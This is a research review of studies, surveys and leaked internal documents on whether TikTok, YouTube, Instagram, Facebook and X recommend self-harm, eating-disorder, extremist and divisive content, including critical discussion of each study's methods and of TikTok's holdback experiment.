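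The page also gives more informative figures. By the group's count, one in four recommended posts broke TikTok's own rules by the second hour. After the researchers simulated worsening body anxiety, the accounts received 19 times as many suicide and self-harm recommendations. This before-and-after comparison is better than none, but the page omits the underlying counts, and a rise from one post to 19 would mean something very different from a rise from 50 to 950. The feed might also have changed over those hours without any change in the accounts' behaviour. The group would have needed parallel accounts that kept behaving as before to rule that out.

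Other campaign claims have even less evidence behind them. According to Eltaher and colleagues, the advocacy group Ekō based its conclusions about suicide content on one TikTok account. The Center for Countering Digital Hate reports in *What I Wish I'd Never Seen*, a page of personal stories, that one in nine YouTube recommendations to young girls is harmful eating-disorder content, but the page does not give the number of accounts or the method.

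Amnesty International ran a better-designed test of TikTok in 2023, using 40 automated accounts posing as 13-year-olds. Some accounts showed an interest in mental health and others did not. After five to six hours, nearly half the videos shown to the interested accounts were potentially harmful, about ten times as many as the other accounts received. This agrees with Jamie and colleagues' finding that a feed responds strongly to behaviour, although the two teams defined harm differently.

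### Whether children's accounts get a safer feed

Platforms say they filter what younger users see. Eltaher and colleagues tested this by comparing accounts registered as 13-year-olds with accounts registered as 18-year-olds. Xue, Corso and colleagues (2025), in *Towards an Automated Framework to Audit Youth Safety on TikTok*, made the same comparison on TikTok in Italy, with ten accounts in each age group.

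| Audit and setting | Harmful share, aged 13 | Harmful share, aged 18 or just over |
|---|---|---|
| Eltaher and colleagues, YouTube, scrolling only | 15% | 8.2% |
| Eltaher and colleagues, YouTube, scrolling between searches | 8% | 8.3% |
| Eltaher and colleagues, TikTok, scrolling only | 7.8% | 5.7% |
| Eltaher and colleagues, TikTok, scrolling between searches | 7.8% | 4.7% |
| Xue and colleagues, TikTok, scrolling only (median account) | 2.3% | 3.4% |
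| Xue and colleagues, TikTok, results of risky searches | 27.9% | 28.4% |
| Xue and colleagues, TikTok, 100 videos labelled by hand | 30% | 52% |

Eltaher and colleagues conclude that children see more harmful videos than adults, but chance could explain much of the gap on TikTok and YouTube, where they describe only one account for each combination of age and behaviour. They also set a low threshold for harm, counting stand-up comedy about political revolutions and parodies of controversial podcasters as low-severity harm. The 13-year-old's YouTube feed with the 15% figure contained no high-severity videos. That account had the least restrictive parental settings YouTube offers, which the researchers chose to represent a child with inattentive parents.

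Xue and colleagues report almost no difference between the age groups, though two of the youth accounts had much higher harmful shares than the rest, at about 14% and 25%. Their labels came from a language model that read only the videos' descriptions, and human reviewers agreed with 59% of its harmful labels. When the reviewers labelled 100 videos, they found harm in 26 of the 50 from adult accounts and 15 of the 50 from youth accounts. Both numbers are so high because half of these videos came from searches for risky terms. The sample is small, but it suggests TikTok was filtering something for younger users and the model's labels hid the difference.

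TikTok sometimes blocked a youth account's search for the English word "alcohol", but a search for the Italian word "alcol" still brought up videos.

Other researchers have tested safety features one at a time, which makes it easier to check a company's promises. For *Teen Accounts, Broken Promises* (2025), the former Meta engineering director Arturo Béjar worked with child-safety campaigners and Cybersecurity for Democracy, a research group led by the computer scientist Laura Edelson. They used test accounts to try 47 of Instagram's safety features for teenagers. They judged that eight worked as described, nine worked with limitations, and 30 were ineffective or no longer available. Meta said the report misrepresented its tools. Many of these features concern messages from strangers or time spent in the app, so the results reflect Instagram's safety programme more than how it ranks content.

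### Politics, misogyny and violence

TikTok's feed adapts more to some interests than to others. In September 2025, Pecher and colleagues ran 32 accounts, eight on each of four subjects: US politics, the flat-earth conspiracy theory, vaccines and climate change. Each account searched for its subject and watched, liked and bookmarked 25 videos that matched its stance. It then spent up to an hour a day for 15 days on the main feed, watching videos that matched that stance and any cooking videos that appeared.

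The accounts interested in politics received 5,117 videos about it, usually 60% to 80% of their feeds. The flat-earth accounts received 735 videos on their subject, the vaccine accounts 126, and the climate accounts six. Cooking videos gradually took over the feeds of these three groups. Popularity doesn't fully explain the difference, because hashtags about vaccines and US politics are both very widely used on TikTok. The company may be holding back subjects associated with misinformation, though outsiders cannot confirm this from the feeds alone. If it is holding them back, it can stop a subject from filling a feed.

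When Pecher and colleagues gave another 32 accounts an interest in cooking from the start, cooking videos dominated their feeds almost immediately, even for the accounts that were also interested in politics. This is relevant to the mental health audits because the engaged accounts in Jamie and colleagues' study had no second interest that could crowd out the first.

The results for misogynist content seem closer to those for political content than to those for vaccine content. In a TikTok experiment by Regehr and colleagues, summarised by Eltaher and colleagues, the likelihood of encountering misogynist content rose fourfold within five days.

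Audits of political slant have produced mixed results. Pecher and colleagues cite studies in which TikTok pushed accounts towards right-wing or far-right videos. But when they ran four accounts in January 2026 that watched both sides of US politics equally, TikTok recommended more videos opposing the right. For *Auditing Political Exposure Bias* (2025), Jinyi Ye and colleagues ran 120 X accounts before the 2024 US presidential election. New accounts received a right-leaning feed by default, while accounts with a political leaning saw more from their own side and less from the other. These findings concern partisan slant and don't show how often X or TikTok recommends calls for violence.

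Few audits have counted violent material separately. In one that did, by Eltaher and colleagues, violent or criminal content made up 0.5% to 2.5% of videos for every type of account on TikTok, YouTube and Instagram. Most of it was low severity. The audit counted footage of crashes and other shocking scenes under "sensitive and mature themes", the largest category overall. The 13-year-old Instagram feed stood out for low-severity hate speech, at 5% of videos compared with 1.3% for the 18-year-old feed. The researchers didn't use any of these accounts to seek out violence, so the figures describe the feed of a new user with no particular interests. They don't show what Instagram or TikTok would recommend to someone already fascinated by attacks.

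### Repeating the audits

Mosnar and colleagues spent about nine person-months trying to repeat earlier TikTok audits. One team's published code was incomplete, and another's was no longer available. In one earlier audit, the accounts had spent less time on relevant videos than on irrelevant ones, which would have signalled the wrong preference to TikTok. The platform had also changed, with advertisements now making up about one item in four and livestreams one in 20. TikTok banned five of the team's accounts towards the end of the experiment and 15 more afterwards. In Italy, it banned accounts so quickly that the team had to give up.

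Mosnar and colleagues ran a revised audit in early 2025, and some of the older findings no longer held. Earlier audits had found that following a creator influenced recommendations most. In the new audit, watching videos had the most influence, especially when an account watched the same video several times. The new audit did confirm an earlier finding that roughly a third of a feed matched an account's interests.

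How much location seemed to change the feed also depended on how they measured similarity. The effect looked large when they measured the share of hashtags that pairs of videos had in common. On that measure, most pairs of accounts in different countries were about a tenth as similar as pairs within the United States. The effect looked modest when they checked only whether the videos had at least one matching hashtag, with scores of about 65% across countries and 80% to 90% within the United States.

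In *Auditing the Audits*, Paul Bouchaud and Pedro Ramaciotti (2024) built a recommender from Twitter data, so that they knew how it behaved, and ran simulated audits on it. They found that an audit's design could change its conclusions.

Mosnar and colleagues also found that many audits may not have sent TikTok the signals they were meant to send. Using European data-protection law, they requested the records TikTok held on their accounts. The records listed the videos the accounts had watched, but for most accounts the likes and follows were missing. Likes and follows were also missing when real people used the website, but those made in the mobile app appeared normally. Baumann and colleagues and Pecher and colleagues both ran their accounts through a web browser, so their likes may have had no effect. Their accounts also watched matching videos for longer, which TikTok does record, so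 the narrowing both studies measured may have come from viewing time alone.

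## What real users were shown: donated records and surveys

Test accounts only show how a platform responds to scripted behavior, so to study harm to real people, researchers have logged volunteers' browsing, collected viewing records that users downloaded from the platforms, and surveyed teenagers. They found much more harmful material in the feeds and viewing histories of people who were already ill or held hostile views than in those of other people. Few of these studies recorded what the same people would have seen in a different feed, so it is harder to tell whether ranking put the material there.

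In browser logging, volunteers install an extension that records the pages they visit and sometimes the recommendations on those pages. It captures real habits and interests, but it misses phone apps, and someone who watches neo-Nazi videos may not agree to install it. Data donation can cover phone use, and researchers can recruit people with a particular illness, but only those willing to hand over their viewing history take part. Surveys can reach tens of thousands of people, including many who would never install an extension, but they depend on respondents' memories and their ideas of what counts as harmful.

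### Who reached extremist YouTube channels

In *Subscriptions and external links help drive resentful users*, Chen, Nyhan and colleagues (2022) tested whether YouTube's recommendations were leading moderate viewers to extremism. They used a browser extension to log the browsing of 1,181 American adults between July and December 2020, for a median of 133 days each. The extension also saved a copy of each YouTube page, showing what YouTube had recommended as well as what people watched. The researchers drew on earlier research and watchdogs' lists to compile 290 "extremist" channels, such as former Ku Klux Klan leader David Duke's, and 322 "alternative" ones, which present discredited views as unfairly marginalised. Joe Rogan's podcast accounted for more than a fifth of the time people spent on alternative channels, so that label covers a good deal of material that is neither violent nor hateful.

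Only 6% of participants watched any video from an extremist channel, and 15% watched one from an alternative channel. About seven people, 0.6% of participants, accounted for 80% of the time spent on extremist channels. With so few people the exact figure is imprecise, but earlier browsing studies found similar concentration.

The heaviest viewers had expressed hostile views before the logging began. Most participants had answered questions about women and race in 2018. Chen and colleagues' model predicted that someone with the lowest score for hostile sexism would watch about five seconds of extremist videos a week, and someone with the highest score would watch 51 minutes. Racial resentment was strongly correlated with hostile sexism, and it predicted viewing only when the model didn't account for sexism.

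People who subscribed to at least one extremist channel accounted for 85% of views of extremist videos. About half the views of alternative and extremist videos came straight after a visit to another website, compared with 41% of views of ordinary videos.

Chen and colleagues then counted how often people went down a rabbit hole, which they defined by four conditions. Each row of the table adds a condition to those above it.

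| Condition | Share of participants | Share of all video visits |
|---|---|---|
| Followed a recommendation to an alternative or extremist channel | 7.3% | 0.17% |
| Moved to a more extreme type of channel by doing so | 5.4% | 0.07% |
| Did not subscribe to that channel | 4.7% | 0.02% |
| Did not subscribe to any channel of that type | 3.0% | 0.01% |

Only 1% of participants, about a dozen people, met all four conditions and ended at an extremist channel. The same rate among all American adults would mean roughly 2.6 million people in five months. Chen and colleagues warn that low rates could still expose many vulnerable people.

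The two conditions about subscriptions can be challenged because they treat a subscription as a sign of the viewer's own choice. If YouTube led someone to an extremist channel in 2017 and that person then subscribed, they would count as a willing viewer in 2020. Chen and colleagues accept this. Their earliest measure of people's attitudes is from late 2018, so they cannot say what YouTube's recommendations did before the 2019 changes.

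Individually, people who subscribed to no extremist channel rarely saw recommendations of extremist videos. But there were so many of these people that together they received 55% of all such recommendations and made 51% of the clicks on them.

Averages are misleading when viewing is this uneven. Among people who watched any extremist video, the mean was eight minutes a week but the median was about half a minute. Budak, Nyhan and colleagues (2024) argue in *Misunderstanding the Harms of Online Misinformation* that most people see little false or inflammatory content, while a small group strongly motivated to seek it out sees a great deal. They want researchers and platforms to measure exposure in that group. Their argument counts against the claim that algorithms are radicalising the general public, but it also makes a company's report that harmful content is a tiny share of all views less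 reassuring. Extremist channels received only 0.5% of the views that Chen and colleagues logged, but a few people watched them for hours.

These findings are about desktop YouTube in 2020. The extension did not cover phones, and the study predates the American launch of YouTube Shorts. Recent test-account audits of Shorts have produced conflicting results.

### TikTok feeds of people with eating disorders

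TikTok users choose less of what they see, so their viewing records are more informative about the feed. In *Does TikTok contribute to eating disorders?*, Griffiths, Harris and colleagues (2024) compared a month of videos delivered to 42 people with eating disorders, three-quarters of whom had anorexia, with those delivered to 49 people without. The records covered 1.03 million videos, about 11,000 per person.

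*Blurring the Boundaries* (Griffiths, Martyn and colleagues, 2026), a later paper from the same Melbourne team, explains how such a donation works. Each participant requests a data file through the TikTok app. The file contains links to the videos TikTok delivered. The researchers use these links to look up each video's hashtags and whether the participant liked it, then sort the videos by hashtag. This method misses harmful videos with innocent hashtags, and probably videos that TikTok has since deleted. If some of the videos reached people through searches or friends' links, the comparison would wrongly attribute those to the recommendation system.

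*How Social Media Targets Women With Eating Disorders*, a psychotherapist's blog post, quotes the 2024 paper as finding that people with eating disorders received 146% more videos about appearance than the other group, 142% more about exercise, 335% more about dieting, and 4,343% more "toxic" videos that promote eating disorders. The two groups used TikTok about the same amount, so the difference was in the mix of videos.

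The 4,343% increase in toxic videos is a 44-fold difference, but the post gives no base rates, so we can't tell how many of these videos people received. If one video in 10,000 was toxic for people without an eating disorder, someone with an eating disorder would have received about 50 in the month. If that rate was one in 100,000, they would have received about five. The fourfold difference in dieting videos is smaller but probably more reliable, since dieting videos are likely to be much more common.

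In their review *TikTok and Eating Disorders*, Griffiths, Hondrogiannis and Brittain (2026) report that people with eating disorders were much more likely to be shown dieting videos, but only slightly more likely to engage actively with them. Likes alone don't seem to explain the difference in what they were shown. The review suggests that TikTok was responding to passive signals such as watch time, which fits the tests in which accounts changed their feeds just by lingering on videos.

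People may still have been interested in the videos TikTok sent them. Someone with anorexia may watch a dieting video to the end three times without tapping "like", perhaps because they are ashamed of watching or wish they could stop. If so, the recommender is responding quite accurately to viewing habits driven by the illness. That may be worse for patients than random recommendations, and they should not expect such videos to disappear just because they stop tapping "like".

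The comparison also does not show which came first. Dieting videos may have contributed to some participants' illness, or people who were already ill may have watched such videos for longer and so led TikTok to show them more, or both. Within the group, people whose feeds leaned more towards these videos had more severe symptoms, but that would be expected either way. Some evidence suggests that illness affects viewing. According to the 2026 review, Strickland and colleagues followed 252 female undergraduates for nine weeks, and those with more disordered eating at the start later engaged more with restrictive dieting videos. However, the analysis did not separate changes within each student from lasting differences between students, so it does not establish which came first either.

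NEDC's *A Study of Tiktok Use* is a recruitment notice for people already diagnosed with an eating disorder to join a Melbourne project scheduled to end in August 2026. Repeated donations from the same people in such a group might show whether feeds and symptoms worsen together, but not whether TikTok contributes to the start of an eating disorder.

Even people looking for help may receive harmful videos. In *Blurring the Boundaries*, Griffiths and colleagues found that half of 250 posts with hashtags about recovery from eating disorders contained elements that promote disordered eating, such as weight comparisons. They also analysed records from 42 people with eating disorders, apparently the same donors as before. Those who received more recovery videos also tended to receive more pro-eating-disorder videos. The rank correlation was 0.91, or 0.81 after allowing for how much TikTok each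 person watched, where 1 would mean that the two rankings matched exactly. This does not show that recovery videos led to the others, since an interest in eating disorders could attract both.

Some users do describe such a sequence. For *'Falling down the rabbit hole'* (2025), Parnell, Hunt and colleagues interviewed 17 people in Britain aged 18 to 25 who had experienced disordered eating. Griffiths and colleagues summarise one of the themes, "View One, See More", as watching a single recovery video and then receiving a cascade of harmful ones.

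### The same person's feed with and without ranking

None of the donated records shows what the person would have seen without ranking. In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) compared ranked and unranked feeds on Twitter (now X). In February 2023, they collected both feeds at the same moment from each of 806 American users. A browser extension copied the first ten posts of the person's ranked feed and hid them from view, and the researchers fetched the ten newest posts from accounts the person followed. They shuffled the two sets and asked the person about every post: what emotions the author expressed, how the post made them feel, and whether they wanted to see posts like it. For political posts, they also asked about hostility towards the other side.

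Posts in the ranked feed expressed more anger than those in the chronological feed, by 0.47 standard deviations overall and 0.75 among political posts. If the ratings followed bell curves of equal width, a random political post from the ranked feed would be angrier than one from the chronological feed about 70% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no difference. Ranked posts were also more partisan and more hostile to political opponents, each by 0.24 standard deviations, and they left readers feeling slightly worse about the other side.

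Users did not seem to want this. Overall, they liked the ranked posts very slightly more than the chronological ones, by 0.06 standard deviations, but they liked the ranked political posts less, by 0.18. Twitter's own experiments had found that ranking made people spend more time on the platform. The survey answers are evidence against the idea that ranking only gives people more of what they would choose. They aren't conclusive, because people may say in a survey that they dislike arguments and still choose to read them.

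Milli and colleagues then rebuilt each person's feed from the roughly 20 collected posts, keeping the ten that the person said they most wanted. The new feed was less angry and less hostile than Twitter's. But nearly all the reduction in hostility came from removing attacks on the reader's own side, while attacks on the other side remained about as common.

Efstratiou, Duskin and colleagues (2025), in *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court*, used the same data to see which accounts had gained visibility from ranking. They matched 188 right-leaning participants with 188 similar left-leaning ones. Posts by Elon Musk, who had bought Twitter four months earlier, appeared in the chronological feeds of 94 of these 376 people and in the ranked feeds of 179. Right-leaning accounts gained visibility, but the advantage disappeared once the researchers controlled for verification, posting style and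 attention from Musk. Accounts that posted more agitating material also gained, as did accounts that Musk replied to or retweeted. These correlations do not show that any account gained because it was agitating, but they are consistent with the finding that ranked posts were angrier.

The two-feed design is the best evidence in this section that ranking changed what people saw. But it measures more than the effect of ordering, because the ranked feed also included posts from accounts people did not follow. The participants were younger and more often Democrats than Twitter users in general, and they rated every post, whereas someone scrolling normally would skip many. Neither paper counted threats or footage of violence, which are very different from angry political posts. X has since replaced the ranking system that the two papers describe.

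### What teenagers say they saw

The largest recent survey on self-harm content covered pupils aged 11 to 18 in England, mostly in Oxfordshire and Liverpool, in early 2025. Bear, Soneson and colleagues report in *Algorithmically driven exposure to online self-harm content* (2026) that 34.5% of the 28,797 pupils who answered the question said they had come across content about self-harm online in the past month. The figure was 24% for boys, 42% for girls, and 63% for trans and gender-diverse pupils.

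Among pupils who had seen such content and explained how, 73% said they had come across it only unintentionally, and 7.5% said they had searched for it. Two-thirds said it had come up in a feed or as a suggestion, equivalent to about 23% of all the pupils who answered the first question. Just over half of those exposed had seen it only once or twice, and 18.5% had seen it several times.

Pupils with higher depression scores were more likely to have seen this content. A pupil who scored one standard deviation higher had 53% higher odds of having come across it only unintentionally, and more than twice the odds of having seen it only by searching. As with the eating-disorder records, this does not show whether the depression or the exposure came first. Depressed pupils might also be more likely to notice or remember such posts.

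Pupils who searched for the content were the most likely to see it often, but they were a small group. Of the pupils who had seen it more than once or twice, about 2,900 had come across it only unintentionally, while about 1,000 had either only searched for it or encountered it in several ways. A measure aimed only at searches, such as showing a helpline number above the results, would therefore miss most of the young people who see the content repeatedly.

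Bear and colleagues did not ask pupils what the content was and deliberately let them decide what counted, so the answers could include a friend's account of recovery as well as posts that encourage self-harm. Some pupils may also have left out content they had searched for, because the survey used the phrase "come across".

The University of Oxford's announcement, *New study reveals a third of adolescents have seen self-harm content online* (2026), reports that two-thirds of exposed pupils saw the content through "algorithmic feed suggestions". These pupils had ticked "It appeared in my feed or was suggested while I was browsing". Their answer is good evidence that they weren't searching for the content when it reached them, but much weaker evidence about the role of ranking. The post may have come from a friend they followed, in which case a chronological feed might have shown it too. Or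 the platform may have been responding to pauses on similar posts the week before, which the pupil had forgotten or never noticed.

The two-thirds figure also doesn't show amplification. Suppose a teenager sees 1,000 posts a week, 900 of them in feeds. If self-harm posts were spread evenly, 90% of them would appear in feeds. Most would still appear there even if the platform halved the number it showed in feeds. On TikTok's main feed, though, the company's software selects every video, so TikTok could have withheld any self-harm video that a user saw there without seeking it out.

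Direct sharing seems to be more important for violence than for self-harm content. *The Hidden Dangers of Social Media* (2025), by Health Professionals for Safer Screens, gives 2024 survey results from the Youth Endowment Fund, a British charity that works to prevent youth violence. Among children who had seen violence online, 50% had seen it on someone else's profile or feed, 35% had received it directly from someone, and 25% said the platform had promoted it, for example on a newsfeed or For You page. In the Oxford survey, only 8% of exposed pupils said someone had shared self-harm content with them. The questions differed, so the comparison is rough, but it is plausible that teenagers share footage of a fight more readily than posts about self-harm. Changing the ranking would not stop them from sending each other a clip, although it might reduce the number who find one to send.

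Repeated surveys can show whether exposure falls after a change in the law. The Molly Rose Foundation, a charity that campaigns for tighter regulation, commissioned a survey of 1,897 pupils aged 13 to 17 in 20 schools just before the child-protection duties in Britain's Online Safety Act took effect in summer 2025. The foundation's *Half of girls saw high risk suicide, self-harm, depression or eating disorder content* reports that 49% of the girls had seen such material within a week, twice the rate for boys. Among all pupils, the figure was over a third. In spring 2026 it was 34%, according to the foundation's *Is the Online Safety Act reducing teens' exposure to harmful content?* (2026), which concludes that the law has largely failed to reduce exposure.

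The two figures suggest that about as many teenagers still see this material. But different research firms carried out the two surveys, and the headline percentage does not reflect how often each teenager saw such posts. If platforms had cut a teenager's exposure from fifty posts a week to five, the percentage would not have changed.

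## What the companies' own research found

The platforms log the posts each person sees, which outside researchers try to reconstruct from donated files and surveys, and they routinely assign millions of users at random to different versions of a feed. In the internal studies that have become public, staff at Facebook, Instagram and TikTok mostly found that ranking favored upsetting posts, or that some vulnerable teenagers saw a great deal of harmful material. TikTok also ran an experiment that could have shown how much a safer feed reduced such exposure. One of the users it left on the older feed was a boy who died by suicide, and the company has not published the results.

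### How the documents became public

Most of this research came out through leaks and lawsuits, so the public documents are not a fair sample. In the American litigation over children's use of social media, Meta, Google, TikTok and Snap handed over more than six million internal documents, according to a Bloomberg Businessweek investigation reproduced in No One Planned This' *The Headline Shook Me*. The plaintiffs' lawyers choose which documents to quote, and often quote only a sentence or two. *Lawsuit alleges social media giants buried their own research* (Duffy, 2025) describes a court brief that includes a chat in which Meta researchers called Instagram "a drug". The chat shows what a few employees thought, but it is much weaker evidence than a study with a sample and a comparison group. Meta says the brief relies on "cherry-picked quotes".

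In After Babel's *Mountains of Evidence*, Jonathan Haidt and Zach Rausch, who campaign for limits on children's use of social media, announce a catalogue of 31 internal Meta studies made public by whistleblowers or litigation.

Other evidence may be missing because the companies never collected it. Jason Sattizahn (2025), a former Meta researcher, said in written answers to the US Senate that lawyers reviewed research on sensitive subjects, including harm to children, at every stage, and that he was often told a study could not go ahead because it would be "risky" for Meta to know the results. Arturo Béjar, a former Meta engineering director, told a Tennessee jury in July 2026 that the company had restricted access to a large study of harmful experiences among young Instagram users, as Dinzeo (2026) reported in *Meta restricted internal study showing harms to young users, US jury hears*.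 If these accounts are right, a lack of internal findings on a harm is not evidence that the harm is rare.

### Facebook's 2018 ranking change

In January 2018, Facebook changed its ranking to favour what it called meaningful social interactions. The new system gave one point for a like, five for a simple reshare and 30 for a substantial comment. The Wall Street Journal described the results in September 2021 in the Facebook Files, a series based largely on documents that Frances Haugen, a former product manager, had copied.

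Facebook's researchers found that misinformation, toxicity and violent content were unusually common among reshared posts. European political parties told the company that the change to its ranking had pushed them towards attacking their opponents. Staff at one Polish party estimated that negative posts had risen from half of their output to 80%. This is the party's own estimate, but it is an example of how ranking can change what people publish as well as what they see.

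Facebook replied that it had made the change to strengthen ties between friends and family, that any ranking system could promote some objectionable posts, and that political divisions had been growing long before Facebook existed. In 2021 it began giving less weight to predicted comments and shares when ranking political posts.

In a 2016 presentation, which the Journal reported on in 2020, a Facebook researcher said that the company's recommendation tools accounted for 64% of all joins to extremist groups. That figure includes people who would have found the groups anyway. If, for example, half of those who followed a recommendation would have joined without it, recommendations caused 32% of all joins. Facebook said it had changed a great deal since 2016, and in 2021 it stopped recommending political groups.

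Former employees gave newer accounts in the BBC documentary *Inside the Rage Machine*, described in a March 2026 BBC report on MyJoyOnline. Matt Motyl, a senior Meta researcher who ran ranking experiments between 2019 and 2023, gave the BBC dozens of internal documents. In one, Meta staff wrote that people react strongly to posts that outrage them, and that "our algorithms presume that users like that content and want more of it". This supports the theory that a model trained on reactions will learn to favour posts that provoke outrage, but the published extracts don't show how many more of these posts people saw as a result.

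Another document compared comments on Reels, Instagram's short-video product, with comments on posts in the main Instagram feed. Bullying and harassment were 75% more prevalent in Reels comments, hate speech 19% and violence or incitement 7%. These figures cover only comments, and the two products differ in audience and format as well as ranking, so the gap can't be attributed to the algorithm alone.

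An engineer whom the BBC called Tim said his team had worked to reduce borderline content until senior management, worried about competition from TikTok, told it to stop. If he is right, Meta at least partly reversed the policy of demoting such content that Zuckerberg had announced in 2018. Tim's account is anonymous, and Meta denies the whistleblowers' claims, telling the BBC that "any suggestion that we deliberately amplify harmful content for financial gain is wrong". But a company can also increase harmful content unintentionally by loosening a limit to win back users, and Meta's denial does not address that possibility.

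### Instagram and body image

The Facebook Files also covered Instagram. The records of the U.S. House of Representatives (2021) include what appears to be a copy of the Journal's article. It describes research from March 2020 in which staff warned that the Explore page, which shows posts chosen by an algorithm, could send users deep into harmful content. The most quoted finding was that, among teenage girls who already felt bad about their bodies, 32% said Instagram made them feel worse. Many people repeated this as a finding about a third of all girls.

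Facebook then released the slides and said it was "simply not accurate" that they showed Instagram to be toxic for teenage girls, according to The Verge's *This is Facebook's internal research on the mental health effects of Instagram*. The company was right that the 32% applied only to girls who already had a body-image problem, but those are the girls critics of the feed worry about most. The research also relied on teenagers' own accounts of how Instagram affected them, which are weak evidence for or against a causal effect.

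In October 2025, Reuters' *Instagram shows more 'eating disorder adjacent' content to vulnerable teens* (2025) revealed a later Meta study that used records of what teenagers saw. 段's summary of the story for the Taiwanese news site cnyes describes the design. During the 2023–24 school year, Meta asked 1,149 teenagers how often they felt bad about their bodies after using Instagram. Researchers then sampled the posts these teenagers saw over three months.

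For the 223 who often felt bad, 10.5% of the posts were "eating disorder adjacent", compared with 3.3% for the others. Meta's category included posts that prominently displayed the chest, buttocks or thighs, judged body types, or concerned disordered eating. It therefore covered many ordinary swimwear photographs as well as material that could encourage an eating disorder. None of it broke Instagram's rules, though parents, teenagers and outside experts had told Meta they considered it potentially harmful.

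Posts that Meta classed as adult themes, risky behaviour, or violence and suffering together made up 27% of what the same 223 teenagers saw, almost twice the share for the other teenagers. An interest in fashion or fitness is therefore less likely to explain the whole difference. Meta's combined figure does not show how much of the material was violent.

Meta's researchers stressed that they had found a correlation, and that some teenagers might have been looking for these posts. They identified vulnerable teenagers by asking who felt bad after using Instagram, rather than by a diagnosis or an earlier measure of mental health. If posts of idealised bodies do affect mood, teenagers whose feeds were full of them would be more likely to say yes. Like the donated TikTok records, the study does not show whether the teenagers were vulnerable before they saw these posts, or how much ranking added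 to the number they saw.

The study shows that Meta could measure the problem. Meta spokesman Andy Stone said the research showed the company's commitment to understanding young people's experiences, and that Meta was working to align what teenagers see with a PG-13 film rating.

### A week without Facebook

Meta had earlier tried a design better suited to finding causes. Around 2020, it worked with the survey firm Nielsen on a study code-named Project Mercury, as Reuters reported in *Meta buried 'causal' evidence of social media harm, US court filings allege* (2025). Some users were to give up Facebook and Instagram for a month and record how they felt. In pilot tests, people who stopped using Facebook for a week reported less depression, anxiety, loneliness and social comparison. Meta then ended the project.

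The plaintiffs in the school districts' lawsuit say Meta buried causal evidence of harm. According to Duffy, one employee asked whether keeping bad results private would look like tobacco companies hiding what they knew about cigarettes. Stone replied that the pilot had failed to deal with "expectation effects". People who stop using Facebook know they have stopped, and if they have read that it is bad for them, they may expect to feel better and say they do. TechSpot reports that Meta staff made a similar objection internally and blamed negative press coverage, while at least one researcher on the project argued that the link with social comparison was causal.

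Meta's objection is reasonable, but it applies to nearly every experiment in which people give up social media, and the company could have foreseen it before the pilot. Neither Duffy nor TechSpot gives the number of participants or the size of the effects, so readers can't tell from their accounts how large an effect participants' expectations would have to explain.

Even a perfect version of Project Mercury would provide little evidence about the effects of ranking, because people who leave Facebook lose messages, friends' photographs and conversations with relatives along with the algorithm, and they gain free time. To isolate the effects of ranking, a company has to change only how the feed is ranked, preferably without telling users which version they have.

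### TikTok's own test accounts

TikTok's internal research first became widely known in October 2024, when Kentucky filed a complaint with faulty redactions after fourteen state attorneys general had investigated the company. Kentucky Public Radio copied and pasted the blacked-out passages and recovered about 30 pages of material, which Allyn, Goodman and Kerr (2024) described in *States probed TikTok for years*.

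Employees ran test accounts to see how quickly they would fall into what they called negative filter bubbles. One wrote that it took 20 minutes after following several accounts devoted to pain and sadness, and that the videos lowered their own mood. Another noticed many videos that mentioned suicide. But a chronological feed would also have been full of sad videos after someone followed those accounts, so the test doesn't show how much the algorithm added.

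In another document, TikTok staff wrote that users enter filter bubbles after 30 minutes of use in one sitting. The company's definition of a filter bubble did not require the content to be harmful, so a feed of only football videos could qualify.

According to TikTok's documents on moderation, human moderators reviewed a video after the first automated check only if it had reached a certain number of views. Some self-harm videos drew more than 75,000 views before TikTok identified and removed them. TikTok also left some material on the app but kept it out of the For You feed or gave it lower priority there, which it could do only once a person or a system had recognised what the material was.

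TikTok said the complaint "cherry-picks misleading quotes and takes outdated documents out of context". A judge sealed the complaint after the passages became public.

### The holdback experiment

In December 2021, TikTok announced that it was testing ways to break up runs of videos on subjects such as extreme dieting and loneliness, which might do harm when watched one after another. By early 2022 it had introduced the safeguard for 90% of its American users. It kept the other 10%, about 15 million people including minors, on the older version as a holdback group, which TikTok calls a backtest. TikTok didn't disclose the group at the time. Bloomberg revealed it in August 2026 from a confidential document that is still under court seal.

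Members of TikTok's safety and algorithm teams wrote the 14-page document in March 2023, after Bloomberg asked about Chase Nasca, a 16-year-old from New York who died by suicide in February 2022. He had no history of mental health problems. TikTok had randomly put his account in the holdback group on 25 January 2022, so its "filter bubble prevention strategies did not take effect on this user by design".

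The reviewers examined the 7,563 videos TikTok had served him in his last two weeks, an average of 540 a day. They classed 73% of them, about 5,500 videos, as within TikTok's rules but with themes such as sadness over a break-up, mental health struggles, suicide awareness or accounts by people who had survived a suicide attempt. Almost 10%, roughly 750 videos, broke the rules. The videos within the rules varied widely, and some may have been meant to help. But even a supportive video about suicide might affect someone differently when it comes among thousands of others on related themes.

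Many of Chase's searches were for sport and comedy. He had also searched for songs about loneliness and hopelessness, and the reviewers thought those searches had probably prompted the recommendations. On the day before his death, he searched for posts about suicide. A school friend told Bloomberg that around the time of the assignment, Chase went from sharing funny videos to sharing posts about suicide.

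TikTok and its critics disagree about the purpose of the experiment. According to the document, TikTok had weighed safety against its ability to measure any change in how many people used the app each day. TikTok told Bloomberg that this was a routine test of whether its safety changes were working. Both accounts can be true, because a single holdback group, which doesn't receive the changes, lets a company measure both exposure to harmful content and lost viewing. The disagreement matters more for judging TikTok's motives than for interpreting the results.

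The size and length of the experiment are harder to defend. The reviewers recommended cutting the holdback group to less than 1% of users and keeping each person in it for seven days instead of six months or a year. According to an update, even the smaller group would leave at least 1.8 million Americans without the safeguard. A former leader of a TikTok safety team told Bloomberg that such tests are common, but that this group was much too large and the test should have excluded minors and dangerous content such as suicide videos. TikTok says it has since refined its testing but did not explain how.

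### What the comparison could measure

TikTok chose the holdback group at random, so a lasting difference between that group's feeds and those of the other 90% would be an effect of the safeguard. The experiment also avoids the argument about neutral baselines because it compares two feeds that TikTok was actually running, but it does not measure what people would have seen in a chronological feed.

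An average across all users might hide the effect, but TikTok could count the users whose feeds became dominated by videos about suicide. If this happened to one person in 1,000 with the safeguard and two in 1,000 without it, the older version would have done this to an extra 15,000 people. TikTok could also measure the effect on plausibly vulnerable people by looking separately at users who had lingered on sad videos before the experiment began. No outside researcher has been able to do that with random assignment on this scale.

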